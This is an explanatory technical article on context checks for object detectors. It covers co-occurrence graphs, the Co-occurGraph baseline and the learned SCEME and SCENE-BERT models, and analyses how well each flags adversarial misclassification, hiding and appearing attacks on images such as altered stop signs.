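# Context checks for object detectors: using object co-occurrence to flag implausible detections

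## What is a context check on an object detector?

A context check flags an object detector's output when the reported objects do not fit together or do not fit the scene. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles and surveillance systems rely on these models, but an attacker can make them report things that are not there by altering the image or an object in front of the camera. Because the alteration may be too faint to notice, a context check tests the detector's output for objects that seldom appear together.

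*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a street scene that contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. An attacker perturbs the image so that the detector labels the crosswalk "boat". That label is not suspicious by itself, since detectors often report boats. But boats and stop signs rarely appear in the same photograph, so a check with a record of which objects appeared together in the training images can flag the pair.

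### Detectors and the attacks on them

Much of the research on context checks uses Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions of the image that may contain an object. The second assigns each region a class or dismisses it as background, and attaches a confidence score. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built the first of the defences discussed here. In *Connecting the Dots*, they considered only attacks on the second stage because they knew of none on the first.

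An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, or to an object in the world, made to cause a wrong output. Digital perturbations change pixel values slightly. Cai and colleagues cap the change to each value at 10 to 50 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Physical perturbations change the object itself. The standard example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a vulnerable model classifies as a speed limit sign. In both cases, the attacker targets a trained model and does not alter its training data.

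Attacks on object detectors have three possible goals. In a misclassification attack, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label, as with the crosswalk. In a hiding attack, the detector misses the object, either because the confidence score falls too low or because the detector classifies the region as background. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that isn't there. Misclassification and appearing attacks both add a false label to the list of detections, and that label may clash with the others. A hiding attack only removes an object from the list, so if every pair of objects was compatible before, every remaining pair still is. A check that looks only for unlikely pairs therefore cannot detect the attack.

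How much the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can calculate how to change each pixel to push the output towards a chosen label. A grey-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters. A black-box attacker does not know the model, and usually prepares the perturbation on a substitute detector, hoping it will also work on the real one. Some black-box attackers can submit images to the real detector and see its outputs. Cai and colleagues studied the harder case in which the attacker sees no outputs and has only one attempt.

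An attacker can know the detector without knowing the defence. Li and colleagues describe their attacker as a strong white-box one, with access to the training data and parameters of Faster R-CNN, but they ran standard attacks aimed only at the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. A high detection rate against standard attacks is little evidence of how well a context check would detect adaptive ones, and much of the disagreement over how far context checks can be trusted arises from this difference.

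### What counts as context

Context here means the other objects, the background and the layout that make an object more or less likely to appear in a scene. The classic account of how an object can fail to fit its context comes from psychology. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed in *Scene Perception* that five kinds of relation are enough to distinguish a well-formed scene from a display of unrelated objects, and illustrated a violation of each with a fire hydrant.

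| Relation | The violation, with a fire hydrant | Does it show in a bare list of labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The hydrant floats in the air | No |
| Interposition | The building behind appears to pass through the hydrant | No |
| Probability | The hydrant stands in a kitchen | Yes, if the list names kitchen objects |
| Position | The hydrant sits on top of a mailbox in a street | No |
| Size | The hydrant looks larger than a building | No |

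Biederman and colleagues call support and interposition physical relations because an observer could in principle see that an object floats, or fails to block what lies behind it, without knowing what the object is. They call the remaining relations semantic because judging them requires knowing what the object is, such as a hydrant. The distinction is imperfect because, as they concede, birds and balloons normally float, so whether a floating object violates support also depends on what it is.

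A detection can be physically or statistically implausible, and the distinction is useful for a defence. A hydrant hanging in mid-air is physically implausible because it contradicts gravity. Hydrants are rarely found in kitchens, but somebody may have put one there, so a hydrant in a kitchen is only statistically implausible. The same is true of the boat beside the stop sign, which could be on a trailer at a junction. An alarm about the boat is evidence of an attack, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often ordinary scenes break the same pattern.

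A co-occurrence check uses counts of the classes that appear together, so it tests probability and none of the other four relations. Biederman and colleagues give the reason in a discussion of human vision. Once a viewer has identified a sink, a stove and a frying pan, a fire hydrant is improbable wherever it stands. But nobody can tell from a list of the objects in a street scene that the hydrant is on top of the mailbox, and a co-occurrence check has only such a list.

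People evidently use more than a list of the objects present. In the experiments, subjects saw each scene for 150 milliseconds. They were slower and less accurate when the object they had to find violated one of the relations, except interposition. When the task was to spot violations, they detected violations of probability no better than violations of position. Human viewers therefore do not seem to identify the objects first and work out their arrangement later. Researchers often motivate context checks by comparing them with human perception, but this makes the simplest checks look more capable than they are, because a person who finds a scene odd is also drawing on position, size and support. Learned models of context capture some of this information by including the background and the layout.

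### From an aid to recognition to a defence

Computer vision researchers first used context to improve recognition, without considering attackers. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba, 2003) related simple statistics of the whole image to the objects it contained. A detector could then use the overall look of a scene to predict which objects were likely to appear, where and at what size.

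Other researchers used context to correct labels after recognition. *Objects in Context* (Rabinovich, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a tennis match in which a system has labelled the objects "tennis court", "person", "tennis racket" and "lemon". The yellow blob looks like a lemon, but "tennis ball" fits the other labels far better. The method first ranked the possible labels for each segment of an image by appearance, then chose the combination that best balanced appearance against how often the labels had occurred together in training images. This raised average accuracy on PASCAL images from 61.8% to 74.2%. Accuracy reached only 63.4% when the associations came from Google Sets, a web tool that listed related items, so most of the benefit came from counting which labels occurred together in real images.

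Rabinovich and colleagues show images in which the correction replaced a correct label, such as "building" or "grass", with a wrong one that fit the neighbouring labels better. This is a reason for a defence to raise an alarm and leave the label unchanged, since a system that silently overwrites unusual labels will erase true detections along with false ones.

Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012), in *A Tree-Based Context Model for Object Recognition*, observed that context models had shown limited benefits partly because most researchers tested them on collections with few object classes, where most images held only one or two. The same three researchers then wrote *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, which treats the odd object as the thing to find, where earlier work had treated it as an error to remove. In one of its examples, an airplane is out of context because a road sign appears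 next to it. This closely resembles the example of the boat and the stop sign, except that nobody has tampered with anything. The task was to find real objects in unexpected places, and a context check used for security will respond to those as well.

In 2020, Li and colleagues applied context checks to security with a system they describe as, to their knowledge, the first to use context inconsistency to detect adversarial perturbations. They were motivated by the case of a stop sign with stickers that make a detector see a speed limit sign. A stop sign usually appears with a stop line, a zebra crossing and street nameplates, so a speed limit sign among them looks wrong. *What's wrong with this picture?* in Route Fifty quotes Amit Roy-Chowdhury, who led the work at the University of California, Riverside, as saying, "If there is something out of place, it will trigger a defense mechanism."

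Working with partners, the Riverside group has since produced both the main defences of this kind and the main attacks on them. The US Army's research laboratory took part in the 2020 defence and the Palo Alto Research Center in the 2022 attack. Roy-Chowdhury and two of his Riverside colleagues, Chengyu Song and Srikanth Krishnamurthy, co-wrote both papers. The group deserves credit for trying to break its own idea. But the attacks and defences share many assumptions about which detectors to use, which images to test on and what context is, so there is less independent confirmation than the number of papers might suggest.

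### The images and the measures

Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 object classes, and its images contain on average 1.4 classes and 2.3 objects. MS COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Microsoft COCO*, has 80 classes in the version these experiments use, and its images contain on average 3.5 classes and 7.7 objects. The difference matters because a context check can't compare an object with others if it is the only one in the image. More than 60% of VOC images contain only one class, compared with 10% of COCO images. Cai and colleagues tested only on images with two to six objects to avoid this problem. That is reasonable for studying context, but it means their results do not describe VOC as a whole.

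Neither collection could reproduce the opening example exactly. VOC has boats but no stop signs. COCO has both, but Lin and colleagues labeled only "things", objects with clear boundaries, and left out "stuff" such as street, sky and grass, although they thought stuff would supply useful context. COCO therefore has no labels for crosswalks or water, and the example is best read as an illustration. COCO's co-occurrence counts also partly reflect how its makers gathered the pictures. To avoid neatly composed pictures of single objects, they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs of classes such as "dog + car", which may make some pairs look more common than they would be in street camera footage.

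Two measures recur in the results. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the check wrongly flags. ROC-AUC is the probability that an attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a check gives four clean images the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacked images the scores 4, 5, 7 and 8. The attacked image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of one attacked and one clean image, so the ROC-AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Using the check also requires choosing a threshold above which it flags an image. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four attacks but also flags one of the four clean images, a false positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 6.5 flags no clean images but misses two of the attacks.

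ROC-AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, so it can conceal a drop in detection at low false positive rates. Li and colleagues tested their system on 1,000 perturbed stop signs from COCO, all of which had already fooled the detector. The system caught 93% of them at a false positive rate of 10%, but 54% at a rate of 0.1%. They counted false positives by image region, and a low rate per region can still mean frequent false alarms per image. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per region would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of clean images with twenty regions each.

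Papers on attacks usually report a fooling rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but they define success differently. Cai and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector gives the chosen object the chosen label and the full list of detections passes the context check. Others count any attack that deceives the detector. If 60 of 100 attempts deceive the detector and 15 of those 60 also pass the check, the fooling rate is 60% under the looser definition and 15% under the stricter one. The bypass rate isolates the check's contribution by measuring the share of detector-fooling attacks that the check does not flag, which here is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

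## How does a co-occurrence graph flag an implausible scene?

A co-occurrence graph has one node for each object class and an edge between any two classes that appear together in the training images. To test a scene, Cai and colleagues look up every pair of labels that the detector reported. If any pair lacks an edge, the check flags the scene. Because the test needs only the labels, it takes little compute and is easy to follow by hand.

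### From counts to an alarm

Cai and colleagues first build a co-occurrence matrix, G, with a row and a column for every class. The entry G(i, j) is the number of pairs of objects with labels i and j that appear together in the training images. The order of the labels makes no difference, so the matrix is symmetric. Suppose the training set contains only five images, with these labels:

1. person, boat
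2. person, car, stop sign
3. person, car
4. boat, car
5. car, stop sign

Counting each pair of classes once per image gives this matrix:

| | Person | Boat | Car | Stop sign | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Boat | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 3 |

Cai and colleagues' definition could mean counting pairs of classes or pairs of objects. An image with three chairs and two tables contains one pair of classes but six chair-table pairs. The choice makes no difference if one shared image is enough to create an edge. Under a stricter threshold, counting pairs of objects would favour things that come in groups, such as chairs.

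The next step is to divide each entry by its row total. Cai and colleagues describe the result as the probability of observing label j given label i, but it is the share of label i's pairings that are with label j. In the example, two of person's four pairings are with car, so the normalised entry is 50%. But two of the three images that contain a person also contain a car, so the probability of finding a car in an image with a person is 67%. The two figures are equal only if images with a person contain, on average, exactly one other class.

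A true conditional probability is the number of images that contain both classes divided by the number that contain the given class. *1st Place Solutions for OpenImage2019* (2020) reports that a person appears in 90.7% of the Open Images training images that have a guitar. Person's share of all guitar pairings would be lower, because guitars also appear with drums and many other things. *Seeing without Looking* (2019) also divides by the number of images, but it counts objects, so its entries are averages that can exceed one. *Re-examining Distillation for Continual Object Detection* (2022) includes a matrix of this kind for VOC, in which an image with a table contains 3.2 chairs on average and an image with a chair contains 0.7 tables. Readers comparing published co-occurrence matrices therefore have to check what the counts in each one were divided by.

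The alarm uses the raw co-occurrence counts, not the normalised matrix. Cai and colleagues keep an edge only if its count is greater than a threshold, η (eta). At η = 0, a single shared image is enough. They print their VOC matrix as normalised percentages rounded to whole numbers, so a cell that shows 0% may still have an edge.

In the last step, a scene passes if its labels form a fully connected subgraph, meaning that each label has an edge to every other. Two objects with the same label share a node, so two dogs count as one. In the example, a detector that reports a person, a boat and a stop sign triggers an alarm at η = 0 because boat and stop sign have no edge between them, although person has an edge to both. Cai and colleagues show the same result for a VOC photograph in which an attack made the detector label three chairs as a dog, a bus and a bird.

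The alarm does not identify which label is false. If the graph has no edge between boat and stop sign, either label could be wrong. In a scene with more objects, it would be natural to suspect the label with the most missing edges, but Cai and colleagues only check whether the whole list of labels passes.

### How much a missing edge proves

An edge may be missing because two objects don't belong together, or because the training set is too small to include an image of both. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain a boat and 40 contain a stop sign. If the two classes were independent, the expected number of images with both would be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2. The probability that no image contains both, so that the edge is missing by chance alone, would be about 0.998^1,000, or 13.5%.

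If none of 50 boat images contains a stop sign, the true rate of stop signs in such images could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is higher than the 4% rate in the whole collection, so the missing edge does not establish that stop signs are rarer near boats than elsewhere.

These figures assume that the collection is one uniform pool, which is seldom true. Lin and colleagues gathered some of the COCO images by searching for 40 types of scene, half indoor and half outdoor. Suppose that all the boats and stop signs in the example come from 500 outdoor images. If the two classes occurred independently among those images, we would expect four images to contain both, and the chance of finding none would fall to about 2%. A missing edge between two outdoor classes is therefore stronger evidence that they tend not to appear together than the simple calculation suggests.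 A missing edge between an indoor and an outdoor class may reflect only how the collectors divided up their searches.

A larger collection helps, but not equally for all classes. The 2017 release of COCO has 118,287 training images, according to Ultralytics, a company that distributes detection software. If two classes each appeared in 1% of those images independently, they would share about 12 images on average, and the chance of sharing none would be less than one in 100,000. But some classes are far rarer, and *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports only 198 examples of the smallest class in COCO. If each example is in a different image, two independent classes of that size would share 0.33 images on average and have no edge 72% of the time. The other class would have to appear in about 1,800 images for the chance of a missing edge to the smallest class to fall below 5% under independence.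 At η = 0, however, a missing edge triggers the same alarm whether the two classes are rare or common.

Smoothing, the usual remedy for zero counts, adds a small constant to every entry. By itself it doesn't help this test, since adding one to every count and raising η by one produces the same graph. It becomes useful when a graded score replaces the yes-or-no edge. One such score is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the number of shared images divided by the number expected if the classes were independent. A score of zero means that the classes appear together as often as chance predicts, a positive score means more often, and a negative score means less often. A pair with no shared images would score minus infinity. Adding one to both the observed and the expected number avoids this and also pulls the score towards zero where there is little data.

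The table compares the approaches on four invented pairs from a collection of 1,000 images. The scores use logarithms to base 2.

| Pair | Images with each class | Shared images | Expected if independent | Edge at η = 0? | Edge at η = 5? | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, stop sign | 50 and 40 | 0 | 2 | No | No | −1.6 |
| Hair dryer, toaster | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.025 | No | No | 0.0 |
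| Car, bed | 200 and 150 | 4 | 30 | Yes | No | −2.6 |
| Skis, snowboard | 6 and 5 | 4 | 0.03 | Yes | No | +2.3 |

At η = 0, the graph rejects the hair dryer beside the toaster, although the data contain almost no evidence about that pair. It accepts the car beside the bed, although the two appear together in far fewer images than chance would predict. Raising η to 5 makes the graph reject the car beside the bed, but it also removes the edge between skis and snowboards, the most strongly associated pair in the table. With a fixed threshold on raw counts, the result depends on how common the classes are as well as how strongly they are associated. If the check flagged only pairs with a smoothed score below −1, it would reject the boat beside the stop sign and the car beside the bed, and accept the other two pairs.

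Setting η above zero still makes sense because large collections contain odd images and labelling errors. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) describes this problem in text. The researchers counted how often pairs of labels appeared within 20 words of each other in a few billion web documents, and found that even bizarre pairs could turn up many times. They discarded pairs below a minimum count, then kept only those with positive mutual information. That suited their aim of helping a classifier choose labels that support each other. A context check also needs the negative scores, because they distinguish pairs that appear together less often than chance would predict from pairs with little data.

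A high η causes more false alarms. In a study of image captioning, *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) selected the COCO images containing a pair of objects that co-occurred fewer than 200 times. These made up 23.6% of the test set. If a context check used the same counts with η at 199, it would flag nearly a quarter of clean images even with a perfect detector. The share is this large, even though 200 images are less than 0.2% of the 113,287 in the training set, because there are many rare pairs and an ordinary photograph quite often contains one.

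### Triples, crowded scenes and new images

The test checks labels two at a time, so it can't detect a combination that is odd only as a whole. In the five-image example, person and boat share one image, person and car share two, and boat and car share one. A scene with all three passes, although no training image contains all three. Cai and colleagues overlook this in their street scene example, where they conclude that person, water and boat appear together in the training data because the three nodes are fully connected. The edges show only that each pair has appeared together, possibly in three different photographs.

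Counting triples would close this gap but make the shortage of data much worse. Eighty classes form 3,160 pairs but 82,160 triples. If a third class appeared in 10% of the 1,000 images discussed above, and all three classes occurred independently, the expected number of images with a boat, a stop sign and the third object would be 0.2. About 82% of such triples would then have a count of zero by chance. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) avoids counting by writing the detections out as a sentence and scoring the sentence as a whole.

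Common classes also weaken the test. People make up 35% of the objects in the VOC images that Verwimp and colleagues analysed, and their averages show that person shares images with all 19 other classes. At η = 0, a scene with a person and one other object therefore passes whatever the other label is. An attack that changes the label of a dog beside its owner to boat or train would not trigger an alarm. To detect the change, the check would need a third object from a class that appears with fewer other classes than person does.

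Crowded scenes, by contrast, are prone to false alarms, because a scene with n different classes has n(n−1)/2 pairs and each could be wrongly flagged. The table is based on the assumption that each correct pair independently has a 1% chance of lacking an edge.

| Different classes in the scene | Pairs to test | Pairs that involve one particular label | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
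| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6% |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 14% |
| 14 | 91 | 13 | 60% |

If one label in a scene is false, only the pairs that include it can reveal the attack, and the rest can only raise false alarms. In a scene with 14 classes, 13 pairs include the false label and 78 don't. More context therefore helps this kind of check less than one might expect, because the number of pairs that can reveal a false label grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the number that can only raise false alarms grows roughly with its square.

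The rate of false alarms depends on how many object classes appear together in an image. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports that no PASCAL image has more than four different classes, while 20 COCO images have 14. *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022) reports an average of 8.87 category co-occurrences per image in COCO and 2.29 in its own photographs, which were taken by people with visual impairments. If those figures count each pair once, an error rate of 1% per pair would cause a false alarm on up to about 9% of COCO images and 2% of VizWiz-FewShot images. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong label can make several pairs look implausible. A threshold that works on simple photographs may still produce too many false alarms on photographs of busy streets.

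Cai and colleagues note that all the natural images in the data set satisfy the test. This must be true at η = 0, because every pair of labels in a training image creates an edge, so it is not evidence that new images will pass. When η is above zero, even training images can fail. At η = 1, three of the five images in the example fail because each contains a pair that occurs only once.

The guarantee also applies to the labels that human annotators assigned, whereas the check runs on the detector's output. Cai and colleagues used four detectors, whose mean average precision was 78–79% on VOC and 35–46% on COCO. This standard measure penalises both missed objects and false detections. At that accuracy, a detector will report some false labels even without an attacker, and some of those labels will lack edges. Estimating the false positive rate requires running the detector and the check together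 on clean images that were not used for the counts. Cai and colleagues do not report a rate measured this way.

The choice of classes also determines what the check can find. The detectors in the VOC experiments had learned COCO's 80 classes, but Cai and colleagues discarded every label outside VOC's 20, including stop signs. If one of these detectors reported a false boat beside a real stop sign, the check would receive only the boat and would pass it, because a single label always passes.

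### Using the detector's confidence

The graph test treats every reported label as certain, so a stop sign detected with 99% probability counts the same as one at 51%. In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues describe a probabilistic alternative called Co-occurGraph, which combines the detector's class probabilities with co-occurrence statistics. They built it as a baseline for their learned defence, which outperformed it in every comparison.

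Li and colleagues build Co-occurGraph from the 20 Faster R-CNN region proposals with the highest class confidence. They choose one region to test and connect it to each of the others, which gives a star-shaped graph with 19 edges. Each node carries the detector's probabilities for all the classes, and each edge carries the co-occurrence statistics from the training images. Because the other regions aren't connected to each other, this model also checks only pairs and misses triples.

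The model then assumes that the label on the tested region is correct and calculates which classes the other regions probably contain. If the tested region has label a, the rule for any other region is:

probability of class b, given a ∝ detector's probability of b × co-occurrence of a and b

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to one. Li and colleagues call the result the posterior relations and compare it with the prior relations, which are the co-occurrence frequencies in the training images. A large inconsistency between the two suggests that label a is false.

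Suppose the tested region is labeled "boat" and the only other region is either a person or a stop sign. In the training images, 98% of the boat's pairings are with a person and 2% are with a stop sign. If the detector gives the other region a 90% probability of being a stop sign, multiplying each label's detector probability by its share of pairings gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for a stop sign and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 for a person. The posterior probability of a stop sign is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%.

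| Detector's probability of a stop sign | Prior, given a boat | Posterior, given a boat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 16% |
| 99% | 2% | 67% |

Li and colleagues give no formula for the inconsistency, but the difference between prior and posterior illustrates the idea. When the other region is probably a person, the two nearly agree. As the detector becomes more certain of the stop sign, the posterior moves away from what the training images predict beside a boat, and the boat looks more suspicious. A doubtful stop sign adds little to the inconsistency, so some of the detector's ordinary mistakes should affect this model less than a test that requires every edge.

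The multiplication causes a problem when counts are zero. If no training image had a boat with a stop sign, the prior would be 0%, and the posterior would also be 0% however certain the detector was. In this simplified version, the inconsistency would disappear in exactly the cases that the graph test flags. Smoothing is therefore essential here, although it makes no difference to the graph test.

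Li and colleagues do not apply Co-occurGraph to hiding or appearing attacks because they cannot model co-occurrence statistics for the background. Annotators draw boxes only around objects, and counting background would add very little information because almost every image has some. If a hiding attack turns a region into background, the matrix has no row for that label, so the model has nothing to compare. If the attack instead lowers the region's confidence, the region may drop out of the top 20 and never enter the graph.

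The same reason is less conclusive for appearing attacks, because the calculation above could run on a false label that is an ordinary class, such as "boat". It could show that a boat fits badly with its neighbours, but it could not compare this with the correct answer, which is that there is no object. Li and colleagues report no scores for Co-occurGraph on such attacks, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. They say that the method cannot detect perturbations in images with only one object.

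## How do learned models represent context?

A learned context model replaces the table of counts with a neural network that learns from clean images what normally surrounds each kind of object. It can use evidence that a list of labels leaves out, such as the road surface around a sign, and combine information from all the objects in a scene at once. The Riverside group has built two such models. SCEME takes as input the numerical features that the detector uses to assign labels, while SCENE-BERT takes only the detector's final labels and boxes.

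### SCEME: context from inside the detector

Li and colleagues built SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl) on top of Faster R-CNN. The detector summarises the pixels in each proposed region as a vector, r, which it uses to label the region. SCEME turns each region into a node, although several regions often cover the same object. It adds one node for the whole scene and connects every node to every other. It builds a new graph for each image, whereas a co-occurrence graph is the same for every image.

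The connections are meant to capture four kinds of context:

| Kind of context | What should be consistent | Example at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Same-object | Regions that cover the same object | Two boxes on one sign get the same label |
| Object-object | Which objects appear together, and their relative position and scale | A stop sign near a street nameplate |
| Object-background | Objects and the background regions around them | A stop sign near road markings |
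| Object-scene | Objects and the image as a whole | A stop sign in a view of a junction |

SCEME doesn't need a label for the background, because it works with features. If the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes a region on a crosswalk, SCEME can use what that region looks like, even though COCO has no class for crosswalks.

The training data do not show which regions lie on the same object and which lie on the background, so SCEME learns how much each region should influence every other region. It does this with attention, which scores each pair of regions by comparing their location, appearance and scale. For each region, SCEME multiplies the features of all the other regions by their scores and adds them up to get the message that the region receives from the rest of the image.

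Two gated recurrent units, or GRUs, then merge this information into the region's own features. A GRU is a small network that updates a stored vector when a message arrives. The region GRU receives the weighted sum from the other regions, and the scene GRU receives the features of the whole image. Each GRU computes two gates, which are vectors as long as r. The reset gate, γr, sets how much of r goes into a candidate replacement. The update gate, γu, sets how much of the original r to keep. In the usual form of a GRU, each number in the vector changes as follows:

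updated value = γu × original value + (1 − γu) × candidate value

If the original value is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.2, a gate of 0.9 gives 0.74, so the message has little effect. A gate of 0.3 gives 0.38, so the message dominates. The gates therefore show how strongly the surroundings changed each part of the region's description.

SCEME averages the outputs of the two GRUs and uses the result to predict a label and adjust the box. Li and colleagues trained it on this ordinary detection task and kept Faster R-CNN's parameters fixed. During training they randomly dropped some of each region's own features, which made the model rely more on context. The trained SCEME detected objects better than the original Faster R-CNN.

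One might expect the defence to compare SCEME's labels with those of Faster R-CNN and raise an alarm when they differ. Instead, Li and colleagues collect the region's original features and the four gate vectors, two from each GRU, into what they call a context profile:

x = [r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2]

The profiles of each class were expected to form a distinctive pattern, so one auto-encoder was trained per class to learn it. An auto-encoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original. Here it compresses the region features and the gates separately, then combines them. Because it has learned to compress only the profiles of one class, it should reconstruct those well and others badly. The difference between the input and the reconstruction is the alarm score.

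Li and colleagues sorted the training profiles by Faster R-CNN's predicted label, even when that label was wrong, so the auto-encoder for "car" also learned from clean regions that the detector had mistaken for cars. This probably makes the check less likely to flag the detector's usual errors, but it may also make the check miss attacks that imitate those errors.

A profile can be suspicious because the region's features are unusual for its label, because the gates are, or because the two do not normally go together. SCEME is therefore partly a check on appearance. Auto-encoders that Li and colleagues trained on the region features alone detected most of what the full profile did. But r carries some information about the surroundings even before any message passing, because features deeper in a network depend on wider areas of the image. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that varies the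 backgrounds behind objects, also starts from the observation that modern detectors can exploit predictable surroundings. Comparing the region features with the full profile therefore shows what explicit messages between regions add to the context already in r, but not how much context contributes in total.

### A stop sign misread as a speed limit sign

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign at a junction. Faster R-CNN proposes several regions on the sign and others on the crosswalk, the street nameplate and the road. The stickers change the features of the regions on the sign, so the second stage labels those regions "speed limit sign".

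SCEME then builds its graph. Each region on the sign receives messages from the crosswalk, the nameplate and the rest of the scene, and the GRUs compute the gates. This calculation uses only features, so the false label does not affect it. Next, the system passes each profile to the auto-encoder for the false label that Faster R-CNN predicted. This auto-encoder has learned from speed limit signs, which usually stand along a road and away from crosswalks, so it should reconstruct the profile badly.

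A simplified profile with two numbers shows how the score is calculated. The first number measures how much the region looks like a speed limit sign, and the second measures how much a nearby crosswalk influences the region. (Real gate values have no such simple meaning.) Clean speed limit signs have values near 0.8 and 0.2, and the auto-encoder has learned to return roughly those values. The attacked sign has values of 0.8 and 0.9 because the stickers changed its appearance but left the crosswalk in place. The auto-encoder returns 0.8 and 0.2, so the second number is off by 0.7. The training loss used by Li and colleagues counts an error this small as half its square, so the score is 0.245. A clean speed limit sign with values of 0.8 and 0.3 would score 0.005. Any threshold between the two scores flags the attacked sign and passes the clean one.

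If the stickers hide the sign instead, Faster R-CNN may classify the sign's regions as background. Those regions usually remain, and SCEME also has an auto-encoder for background, so it can test whether they look like normal background in this scene. Fewer than 1% of the hiding attacks in the experiments left no region to test.

Li and colleagues did not test this exact mistake because neither VOC nor COCO has a class for speed limit signs. COCO also has few examples of some classes, with more than 100,000 people but fewer than 1,000 hair dryers. Li and colleagues therefore trained COCO auto-encoders for only 11 of the 80 classes, plus background. Ten were the classes with the most context profiles: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. They added stop sign because attacks on stop signs had received much attention.

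The restriction applies to the false label, because that label determines which auto-encoder the system uses. In the COCO experiments, an attacked stop sign could turn into a car or a giraffe, but not into a traffic light or a boat, so these experiments could not have tested the false boat from the opening example. Most of the possible errors were much cruder than confusing one road sign with another. For VOC, Li and colleagues trained auto-encoders for all 20 classes and background.

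### SCENE-BERT: a scene as a sentence

SCEME depends on the internal features of one type of detector. In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues present a method that also learns context, but without those features. It writes the detector's output as a sentence and uses a language model to check whether each word fits the rest.

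Each detected object becomes one word that combines its class and rough location. The location is the cell of a 3×3 grid that contains the centre of the box, so a car in the middle of the image and a car in the top left corner are different words. This gives 20 × 9 = 180 possible words for VOC and 80 × 9 = 720 for COCO. Yin and colleagues chose coarse cells partly to tolerate attacks that shift a box slightly. The words don't encode size, so a hydrant as large as a building produces the same word as a normal one with the same centre.

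Yin and colleagues train the model, SCENE-BERT, to predict one or more hidden words in a sentence from the words that remain. They use RoBERTa, a version of the language model BERT, because it considers the words on both sides of a hidden word. This suits scenes, whose objects have no natural order.

To test an image, the system hides each word in turn and records SCENE-BERT's confidence in the word the detector reported. If that word is not among the model's predictions, it scores zero. The image's score is the lowest of these word scores, and the system raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

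The example street scene has a stop sign in cell 3, a car in cell 4, a person in cell 5 and a bicycle in cell 8. The table gives invented scores for the clean scene and for three attacks on the bicycle.

| Hidden word | Clean scene | Bicycle becomes boat | Bicycle becomes motorcycle | Bicycle disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, cell 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Car, cell 4 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
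| Person, cell 5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object in cell 8 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.07 | – |
| **Score of the image** | **0.09** | **0.001** | **0.07** | **0.13** |

With a threshold of 0.01, the check catches the boat and misses the other two attacks. The boat also lowers the scores of the true objects, because the model now uses it as context when predicting them. The motorcycle fits the street almost as well as the bicycle did. Hiding the bicycle raises the score of the image, because it removes the word that was hardest to predict.

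A hiding attack can lower the score if a remaining object is unlikely to appear without the hidden one. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch, which is normally on a person or a table and looks odd if the detector reports neither. Hiding one person in a group changes the score very little.

SCENE-BERT predicts each word from all the others, so in principle it can recognise a combination that is odd only as a whole, which a graph of pairs cannot. It should also raise fewer false alarms in crowded scenes. For 14 objects of different classes, it makes 14 predictions, while the graph checks 91 pairs. If each prediction or pair check had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 13% for SCENE-BERT and 60% for the graph. However, each of SCENE-BERT's predictions may be more likely to cause a false alarm than a pair check, because an ordinary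 object can be hard to predict when many others would fit equally well.

The grid makes the check stricter. Yin and colleagues tried a relaxed version that tested only the class, and it did worse against all three types of attack on VOC. But combining class and location means the model initially treats "car in cell 4" and "car in cell 5" as unrelated words. It has to learn from examples that both are cars, which is harder for rare classes because their few examples are spread over nine words.

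Yin and colleagues trained SCENE-BERT on human annotators' labels, so, like the graph test, it may flag a detector's ordinary errors as violations of context. They suggest the alternative of training it on a detector's output for clean images, which would expose the model to typical errors and require no human labels.

### Comparing the two designs

| | SCEME | SCENE-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Features and labels of the proposed regions | Labels and box centres |
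| Sees appearance and background | Yes | No |
| Sees the size of objects | Yes, through the region features | No |
| COCO classes it can test | 11 of 80, plus background | All 80 |
| Works on an image with one object | Yes | No |
| Needs retraining for a new detector | Yes, and it needs a detector with a region stage | No, if the classes stay the same |
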